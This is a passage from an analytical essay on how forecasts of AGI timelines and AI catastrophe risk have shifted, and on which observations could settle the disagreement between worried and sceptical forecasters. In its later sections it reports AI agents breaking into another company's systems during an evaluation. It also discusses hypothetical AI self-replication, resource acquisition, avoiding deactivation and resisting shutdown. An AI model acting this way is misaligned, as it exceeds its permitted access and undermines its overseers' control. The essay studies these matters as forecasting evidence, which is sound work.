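| Metaculus, AGI | About 2070 (in 2020) | 2031 (in late 2024), then 2033 (in early 2026) |
| Cotra, transformative AI | 2050 (in 2020) | 2040 (in 2022) |

The researchers' main date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in little over a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also invited authors from more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference.

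Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. The survey included 32 of the same tasks in both years, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. The expected dates came forward by an average of one year, though 11 moved later. The researchers expected AI to do most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move, but the contrast suggests that they weren't firmly committed to their date for human-level AI.

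Some of the nearer dates were too late as well. In 2022 the researchers expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, and a year later in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests AI could perhaps already do this in 2023. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, carried out another in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon" in its *FAQ*.

Forecast dates have moved later as well as earlier. The Metaculus date moved about two years later between early 2025 and early 2026. In 2025, the AI Futures Project also moved its dates later, then brought them forward again in 2026. New people keep joining the Metaculus question, which may account for some of its movement.

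Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, on forecasting platforms and in models based on computation. This agreement strengthens the signal only to the extent that the sources are independent. The people behind them watched the same AI systems improve and often read each other's forecasts.

### How much the wording matters

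Half of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 or 50 years. People who answered in years put the 50% point 17 years away, and people who answered in probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date gives both estimates equal weight.

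The effect of the wording was thus larger than the 13-year change between surveys. But the wording can't explain that change, because both surveys used both versions. Even the 34-year estimate from 2023 was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years from 2022.

Forecasts differed by 69 years depending on whether the survey asked about occupations or tasks, although an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The people asked about occupations had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and some may have been imagining when employers would adopt the machines. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the published dates depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

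Questions about risk have similar problems. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10% for the same outcome caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI. The second possibility is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent.

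The largest effect appeared in a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament. Some people gave their estimates of extinction risk as percentages. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were nearly a million times lower.

It is unclear how much this applies to experts. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member guessed that it had affected the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. One reader replied that even a much smaller effect could change the estimates a thousandfold. AI Impacts doubts that researchers who answer 5% mean something tiny, because they could easily have entered 0% or 1%. It also points out that researchers who have thought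 more about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers.

### Asking the same people twice

When different people answer a survey each time, we can't tell how many individuals changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) is an early exception because it includes 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019. Their combined forecast for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the difference was not statistically significant.

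A better source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

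The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The participants had all seen the same nine months of AI progress. About three quarters of them stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point. The averages hide most of this movement. Jern and colleagues showed that people who move in opposite directions on the same evidence can't all agree on how probable that evidence was under each hypothesis.

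LEAP's dates for AGI are later than those of most specialist AI timeline forecasters. Its definition requires AI to beat 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. When the 20% chance that it doesn't is included, the experts' probability reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

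This question is about what the panel will think, which is easy to confuse with what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute confused the two in its first LEAP results and corrected them after critics objected, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

The panel also seems to expect current trends to slow down. When the 2026 survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 8 hours by 2030. That implies a doubling time of at least 18 months, compared with about four months for recent growth in 50% horizons. The experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. One early result doesn't show that the trend will continue, but forecasters in the 2022 tournament would also have done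 better on AI if they had expected faster progress.

### Whether risk estimates followed

The researchers' estimates of risk hardly moved between 2022 and 2023, while their date for human-level AI came forward by 13 years:

| Outcome | Median, 2022 and 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | 5% in both | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Failure to control AI causes extinction or similar | 10% in both | 20.5% | 19.4% |
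| The long-run effect of human-level AI is extremely bad | 5% in both | 14% | 9% |

The medians may hide small changes because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%. The questions are also not very sensitive to timelines, because none has a deadline and the last one tells people to assume that human-level AI will exist. People who expect AI sooner should give higher answers only if they think an earlier arrival leaves less time to make AI safe or makes the transition more dangerous in some other way. A version that asked about the next 100 years would have been more sensitive, but the survey first included it in 2023, so there are no earlier answers to compare.

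LEAP has asked experts how risk depends on the speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. That estimate rises to 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

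Even a large change of mind about the speed of progress would have a modest effect on such a person's overall risk estimate. If these two scenarios were the only possibilities, raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40% would raise the risk from 3.6% to 5.2%. This may partly explain why risk estimates have moved less than timelines. But the comparison is between two scenarios at one time, so it doesn't show how the experts' own estimates have changed.

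Concern seems to have grown in 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of permanently losing control of AI "in the very near term". In a survey of AI researchers covered in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. However, these answers are to different questions, and neither is a probability estimate. Someone could come to favour a slowdown because AI is arriving sooner, without thinking catastrophe is any more likely.

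### Newcomers moved most

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how people's estimates changed over one evening. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. In surveys both before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming companies develop it largely unimpeded.

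The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from about 51% to 57%. People who already knew more about the subject changed less:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
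| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two experts changed their answer, which is little evidence that experts in general would become less worried. The smaller changes among people who knew more are easier to explain and aren't necessarily a sign of stubbornness, since someone who has already taken an argument into account shouldn't change their estimate when they hear it again.

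But the four groups had started with similar estimates. If the arguments had a lasting effect on most people who heard them, those who already knew them well should have started higher than the newcomers. Perhaps the people who knew the arguments had also heard good counterarguments, or perhaps the effect of such a talk wears off. Some newcomers may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The audience was also unusual because it had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The surveys were anonymous, so it is hard to follow up with the same people to find out whether the change lasted.

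## Which observations would separate the camps

People who already know the arguments about AI risk rarely change their estimates much when they hear them again. New observations could have more effect, but an observation can bring two sides closer only if they gave it different probabilities beforehand and it bears on the question they dispute. Two forecasters may disagree about whether AI will pass a difficult exam next year, but the result won't affect their dispute about catastrophe if neither thinks the exam is relevant to it.

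A crux is a question whose answer would change a forecaster's estimate of something else. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute spent two months helping worried and sceptical forecasters look for useful ones. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and define two measures of a crux's usefulness. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in December 2025.

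### Value of information

The first measure, value of information, is how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer to a question. Let r be the forecaster's current estimate of the risk and c the chance that some event happens. The estimate will become r₁ if the event happens and r₀ if it doesn't. Then

value of information = c × K(r₁, r) + (1 − c) × K(r₀, r)

where K measures the size of a change from an old estimate q to a new estimate p:

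K(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Statisticians call K the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If we score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, K is how much someone who has switched from q to p expects the switch to improve their score. The institute uses logarithms to base 10.

In one of its examples, a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25%. An event with a 20% chance would lower this to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%. The numbers are consistent, because 20% of 6.2% plus 80% of 29.7% is 25%. The formula gives

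0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127

Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.244 to the same person, so this event is worth about 5% as much. Its value is low because it probably won't happen, and in that case the estimate rises by less than five percentage points. If it did happen, it would be fairly strong evidence against a catastrophe, since it is five times as probable if there won't be one as if there will.

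A question has no value of information if neither answer would change the estimate. In *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's published data from the study, one sceptic gave a 15% chance to a set of serious AI-assisted cyberattacks by 2030 and put the risk of extinction from AI at 3% whether or not the attacks happened.

An event that would change a forecast a lot can still have little value of information if it is unlikely. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% after two AI-caused disasters, the second at least ten times as deadly or expensive as the minimum set for the first. But the median sceptic gave such a pair of disasters only a 0.25% chance by 2030. Sceptics who are consistent can't expect to change their minds this much very often, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to learning something that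 raises it to 1%.

### Value of discrimination

The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much closer two people should expect to be once they know the answer. If their estimates are a and b, their disagreement is

D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a)

This equals the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the gap between the logarithms of their odds. The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the expected disagreement later:

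D(a, b) − [c × D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − c) × D(a₀, b₀)]

The two people usually disagree about c as well, so the institute pools their views using the geometric mean of their odds. They should expect to end up closer together if the result is positive and further apart if it is negative.

Suppose one person puts the risk at 60% and the chance of AGI at 99%, while another puts both at 1%. Both would put the risk at 60% if AGI arrived. Their disagreement is 1.28 now, and it would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.53 if it didn't. The pooled chance of AGI is 50%, so the expected disagreement is about 0.77 and the value of discrimination is about 0.52. Whether AGI arrives is a very good crux because most of their dispute about risk comes from their dispute about AGI.

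The best crux in the 2023 study was much weaker. It asked whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. These are the answers of the pair for whom the question had its median value of discrimination:

| | Sceptic's estimate of risk | Worried forecaster's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
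| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If an evaluator finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If none does by the end of 2030 | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The sceptic gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and the worried forecaster gave 31.5%. Pooling these gives 22%. On the logarithmic measure, their expected disagreement falls by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply this percentage to the gap in percentage points and get an expected gap of 21.5 points, while weighting the gap under each outcome by its probability gives about 21.7. The two forecasters move closer only if evaluators don't find the abilities, almost entirely because the worried forecaster lowers their estimate of the risk.

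The calculation also shows that an observation can have a positive value of discrimination only if the two sides disagree beforehand about how likely it is. By the worried forecaster's own figures, their estimate should stay at 22.9% on average, because a consistent person can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. The average falls to about 21.9% only if we use the pooled 22% chance of the event instead of their own 31.5%.

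### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, 22 people took part in an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle their disagreement. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the previous year's tournament. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected their estimates to exceed 10%.

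The organisers wanted to test a common complaint about the tournament, that the two sides had barely engaged with each other. This time the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. They debated online, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two tried to summarise each other's views and come up with cruxes. Participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour.

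The study counted human extinction as an existential catastrophe, along with a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The estimates of such a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 changed little:

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
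| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small convergence came partly from the news. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited growing attention from governments and the public after GPT-4's release. Yet the worried group had said that particular policies would hardly change their estimates. This suggests that people are not very good at predicting what will change their minds.

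Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's main arguments well. People who take part in adversarial collaborations often don't change their beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

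The groups trusted different people and different kinds of argument. The worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. Each group's most informative question about the period before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. That question had the most negative value of discrimination in the study. The researchers probably won't halve their estimates, and in that case the gap in the median pair would grow from 30 points to about 34.

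Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One suggested that worried people use long arguments because they are predicting a break with history, while sceptics can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that this one is wrong too. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely those people would have been to change their minds if the argument were right. They had already underestimated AI progress in the tournament, which makes their resistance somewhat less informative.

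### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The groups were closer when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. The set included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being, all caused by AI. These are the median chances that at least one of them happens:

| Period | Worried participants | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
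| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each number is a separate median. In the last row, the worried group puts the chance of a bad outcome at about 40%, and the sceptics put it at about 30%.

The gap between the two groups depends on both the outcomes counted and the period covered. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the worried group's final estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes over the same period, it was less than five times as high. In percentage points, however, the wider set increased the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer period reduced it.

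The dispute about risk is partly about when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date for this was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups disagreed much less about when AI will match people at most mental work. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Sceptics expected delays from slow progress in robotics, a long tail of tasks that still need people, and the chance that society decides not to use powerful AI widely. Evidence on those delays could separate the groups better than evidence that AGI is close.

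### Conditional trees

The collaboration asked about each event separately, so its participants never said how they would react if several happened together, although many of the events would probably have a common cause. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method that can deal with this. They asked experts to build simplified networks of forecasting questions, in which the answer to one question affects the probabilities of later ones.

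Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will do most AI research by 2030. An evaluator then has a 40% chance of finding dangerous abilities if it does, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The tree has four paths:

| AI does most AI research | Evaluator finds dangerous abilities | Chance of this path | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20% | 30% |
| Yes | No | 30% | 10% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 12% |
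| No | No | 45% | 4% |

The overall risk is 11.4%. Learning only that AI does most AI research raises it to 18%, and learning only of the evaluator's finding raises it to 26%. Treating the two as independent and multiplying their effects on the odds would give 38% after both. The tree gives 30%, because the finding raises the estimate partly by suggesting that AI is doing most of the research. The evaluator's answer matters most if AI is doing most AI research, when it moves the estimate by up to 12 points, compared with about seven at most if it isn't.

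The institute developed the method between May 2022 and October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled generalist forecasters. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) then opened the results to public forecasts of whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, and how that probability depends on each of the four most informative earlier events.

People with different views may divide the future into different steps, which may make it hard to agree on a tree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests using the structure of someone else's model with your own probabilities. If your answer is then close to theirs, the disagreement was probably about the structure. If it is still far from theirs, the differing probabilities show which questions to investigate.

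### What the two groups predicted

The 2023 study is useful now because it recorded the groups' predictions before the events of the past three years. The table shows median answers to questions related to the observations that people most often propose as tests. The last two columns give the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens and if it doesn't. The numbers are separate medians, so they don't combine exactly.

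| Event by 2030, unless stated | Chance: worried | Chance: sceptics | Risk: worried | Risk: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 100-fold gain in AI efficiency within a month | 15% | 2% | 32% / 23% | 0.30% / 0.10% |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| An evaluator finds AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
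| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% / 18% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Most people who have studied it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| World output rises at least 15% above its previous peak in one year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 26% / 20% | 0.50% / 0.10% |

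Each group had only 11 people, so many of the differences in how useful the questions seem could be due to chance. The answers were also unstable. When the worried group spent ten minutes on the question about two growing disasters, their median estimate of the risk if those disasters happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, below their starting estimate.

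### Faster AI research and longer projects

Measurements showing that AI research is accelerating would mainly affect forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because faster research should bring it sooner. The study included no question about such an acceleration, so there is no record of what either group expects. Its closest question was about a far more extreme event, a 100-fold gain in efficiency within a month.

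The evidence as of December 2026 is mixed. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. In *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Decrypt (October 2026) wrote that Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration of its own progress. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

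Both could be right, since they describe different companies and measure progress in different ways. Outsiders can't check much of METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Google DeepMind's position has also become less clear. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Taking the same measurement at several companies would separate the timeline camps much better, provided each camp published its expected result first.

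Sarma and colleagues propose revising forecasts that put AGI far away if AI either substantially automates more than half of AI research or completes software projects that take several weeks without human help. Neither group in the 2023 study forecast either event. Both groups did forecast whether AI would reliably write long programs without bugs, but both thought it likely, so success would not favour either side.

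Time horizons provide a better test of the timeline camps. The median LEAP expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, but if the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach eight hours before the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project's forecast that AI will automate coding around 2028 or 2030 depends on growth continuing at close to that faster rate. A few more measurements should show which camp is closer to being right, although METR's longest tasks take people only about 30 hours, which limits how long a horizon it can measure.

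AI has already done some projects that used to take much longer than a few weeks. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (404 Media, October 2026) describes hobbyists using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games, a job that used to take teams of volunteers years. But *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, October 2026) notes that this work suits AI because a program can automatically compare the result with the original game. Most software projects have no finished version to copy. These cases are evidence for earlier timelines, but they don't clearly meet the trigger, especially if people guided the work.

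### Dangerous abilities and power-seeking

The groups gave very different probabilities to an independent finding that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Such a finding would raise the median sceptic's risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% and leave the median worried participant's at 25%. The groups would still be 24 points apart, but the ratio between their odds would fall from about 330 to about 33.

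The worried group's reactions were mixed. Some thought a finding would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others thought it would mean evaluators were catching problems in time. So it would matter a lot to them whether the finding came from a careful test or after an escape.

The question is still open in December 2026, with four years left. METR's October review of Anthropic's models attributed their low risk mainly to limited capabilities, which suggests that the models of July did not yet have the full set of abilities. That month, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems. The incident showed some of the relevant skills, but not that the agents could keep running despite determined efforts to stop them.

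The incident bears more directly on harmful power-seeking outside tests. One question in the study was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $10 million after it sought power, and hacking counted as seeking power. The worried group gave this a 30% chance and the sceptics 5%. If we count the incident as a yes, it is six times as probable on the worried group's forecast as on the sceptics'. But this ratio applies only to the short-term forecasts, not to catastrophe itself. By the sceptics' own answers, a yes would raise the median sceptic's probability of catastrophe only to 0.20%.

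The groups also estimated the chance of a much more serious event by 2030, in which an AI causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days. The worried group gave it a 17% chance and the sceptics 3%. The July incident fell far short of both thresholds. Four years remain, so the fact that no such event has happened yet is only very weak evidence against either group's forecast.

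### Alignment methods and economic growth

Progress on alignment would mostly change the risk estimates of people who already think alignment is the main difficulty. Both groups gave a 5% chance to a widely accepted theoretical solution by 2030. Such a solution would lower the median worried participant's estimate to 2% and leave the median sceptic's unchanged. That would bring the groups much closer, but it probably won't happen, and without it they would end up slightly further apart. The worried group also chose the experts who would judge the solution, which gave sceptics little reason to care about the verdict.

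No such solution exists as of December 2026, and the practical results are mixed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reports that AI agents reduced ten measurable problems, including deception, in small models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, December 2026) explains that Anthropic's team is moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely because this has proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are working better, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

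These results could support either side. Someone who expects developers to fix problems as they arise can point to the ten problems the agents reduced. Someone who expects the most dangerous problems to be hard to detect can reply that the agents worked on failures researchers already knew how to measure. A better test would be to hide a serious flaw in a model and see whether independent teams could find and remove it. The 2023 groups made no predictions about such a test.

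The groups disagreed strongly about whether economic growth would surge. Every worried participant gave at least a 15% chance to world output jumping by 15% in a year before 2070, and no sceptic gave more than 11.2%. For the worried group, this question had the highest value of information of any. But opinions on what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe did not divide along group lines. Across both groups, ten people thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign of AI powerful enough to be dangerous, and others as a sign that people had managed to control powerful AI.

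Growth is thus a good test of how quickly AI will transform the economy but a poor test of whether it will cause a catastrophe. There is no sign yet of explosive growth. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised American output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom, and calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Few people on either side expected explosive growth by 2026, so its absence is only weak evidence against it happening later.

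### Why solved benchmarks can leave risk estimates unchanged

One of the study's questions was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the remaining problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The answer is almost certainly yes. Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. How much credit OpenAI deserves is disputed, but the rival work also relied heavily on AI.

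The worried group had given AI a 10% chance of solving one of these problems, and the sceptics had given it 20%. The result should make little difference to either group's estimate of risk. The median worried participant had put the risk at 20% if AI solved one and 24% if it didn't, and the median sceptic had put it at 0.12% and 0.10%.

Such results affect timelines more than risk forecasts because they are evidence of how quickly AI is improving. Someone who thought AI would need decades to do original research should now expect AGI sooner, although mathematics may be easier for AI than jobs in which nobody can check the answer. But both groups already thought very capable AI would probably arrive by 2100. If a breakthrough made that certain, the sceptics' forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.12% to 0.13% and the worried group's from 20% to about 23%. This assumes that a catastrophe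 requires such AI and that the chance of catastrophe given such AI stays the same.

Forecasters who think an earlier arrival is more dangerous in itself should say how much the risk depends on the date. Otherwise, nobody can work out in advance how a surprising benchmark result should change their estimates.

### How vague criteria let both sides claim support

The July incident shows that even a question with detailed criteria can be hard to settle. The study lists hacking as power-seeking behaviour, but the question also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system. Ending the evaluation might meet that requirement, or the developer might have to withdraw the model. Someone could also argue that agents trying to learn how an evaluation works are not seeking power. Worried and sceptical forecasters could therefore disagree about whether the predicted event happened.

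The question about an evaluator's findings has a similar problem. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was unsure what avoiding deactivation would involve. On a demanding reading, a model would have to do work that would take a team of human engineers, because the most advanced models need specialised hardware. On an easier reading, it might only have to avoid one shutdown attempt. One sceptic in the study pointed out that an AI could meet the criteria "only barely" and never use these abilities outside a test.

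People may also imagine different events when they hear the same question. Asked about an AI resisting shutdown, a worried forecaster may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic pictures a program ignoring a command in a laboratory. Their conditional forecasts could then differ greatly even if they would react identically to either event. This would make the 2023 groups seem to disagree more about the evidence than they do.

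Making a question precise can also make it less relevant to the dispute. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports one part of an adversarial collaboration on consciousness, warns that tests on which every theory makes a prediction may measure something peripheral. The forecasting study's question about American growth is easy to settle, but the median participant in each group thought the answer had no bearing on catastrophe.

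It would help to ask narrower questions in advance about incidents like July's. Forecasters could separately predict whether an AI will break into real systems against its instructions, whether it will try to stop people from shutting it down, and whether the damage will exceed a stated amount. They could also record how each answer would change their estimate of risk, and agree on a judge both sides trust.

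## Ways to state a forecast when ignorance dominates

Clearer questions would make forecasts easier to score but wouldn't supply the missing evidence. When a forecast rests mostly on judgement, a single probability can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. People have proposed instead using a set of probabilities, separate numbers for the evidence for and against, or scenarios without probabilities. Davidson's estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 is a good test case for these alternatives because its most important inputs are judgements.

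### What one number leaves out

The 8% is a weighted average of Davidson's four versions: trials counted by calendar year, by research and by computation, and AGI being impossible. Leaving aside some smaller adjustments, the calculation is

0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.1 × 0% = 8.1%

Readers who see only the result can't tell how much it depends on the weights. Weights of 50%, 20%, 10% and 20% give 5.1%, while weights of 10%, 20%, 60% and 10% give 11%.

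The average also doesn't show how much the forecast would change with new evidence. Suppose another forecaster reaches 8% by giving 53% weight to the computation version and 47% to AGI being impossible. If both learned that AGI is possible, this forecaster's estimate would rise to 15%, but Davidson's would rise only to 9%.

Philosophers describe this as a difference between the balance of evidence and its weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares two coins. One is a coin you know is fair and have seen land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and the other is a coin you know nothing about. You might give heads a 50% chance in both cases, but you have much more evidence about the first coin.

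Defenders of single probabilities reply that the two coins differ in how much new evidence changes the estimate. Under Laplace's rule, one more head raises the estimate for the unknown coin from 50% to 67%, but only to 50.5% for the coin with 50 heads in 100 tosses. This is a good reason to report how a forecast would change with new evidence as well as the forecast itself. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this difference in updating doesn't justify many people's preference for betting on the fair coin. A single probability also makes at least one side of any bet acceptable, so a forecaster who gives 8% can't decline both sides on the grounds of knowing too little.

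### A set of probabilities needs a decision rule

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern reviewed Davidson's report before publication and objected to combining everything into one number. He would instead keep a set of probabilities, each with its own weight. He asked whether Davidson would really bet large sums on the report's range, and suspected that it left out factors nobody had thought of. He thought ten smart people would probably come up with more, such as a government opposing AI research or a country attacking another to stop it building AGI first.

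Halpern thought the report's main gap was that it didn't connect its probabilities to decisions. The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value, but that requires a single probability. Given a set of probabilities, an action can look best under one and worst under another, so we need a different rule. Halpern prefers one based on regret, which is how much worse an action turns out than the best alternative would have.

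Davidson's four versions show how the choice of rule can matter. Suppose a funder is deciding whether to prepare for AGI, with these payoffs:

| | AGI by 2036 | No AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 10 | 0 |
| Don't prepare | 1 | 1 |

At 8.1%, preparing has an expected value of 0.81, so a funder who maximises expected value won't prepare. A funder who minimises the largest expected regret across the versions will prepare. Preparing brings a regret of 1 if AGI doesn't arrive, so its expected regret is at most 1 in any version. Not preparing brings a regret of 9 if AGI does arrive, so its expected regret is 0.15 × 9, or 1.35, in the version that gives AGI a 15% chance. Applying Davidson's initial weights doesn't change this funder's choice, because no version has more weight than the 15% one.

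In reply, Davidson agreed that averaging the versions makes sense only for someone who maximises expected value, and described the report as a simple starting point. Davidson also gave an example in which the regret rule favours investing in AI safety even though AGI is far away on four of the five equally weighted views.

Without weights, the regret rule can allow one extreme member of the set to determine the choice, even if hardly anyone believes that member. Adding a member that gives AGI a 90% chance would raise the largest expected regret of not preparing from 1.35 to 8.1. Halpern's weights limit this effect but require someone to choose their values.

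### Separating the evidence for and against

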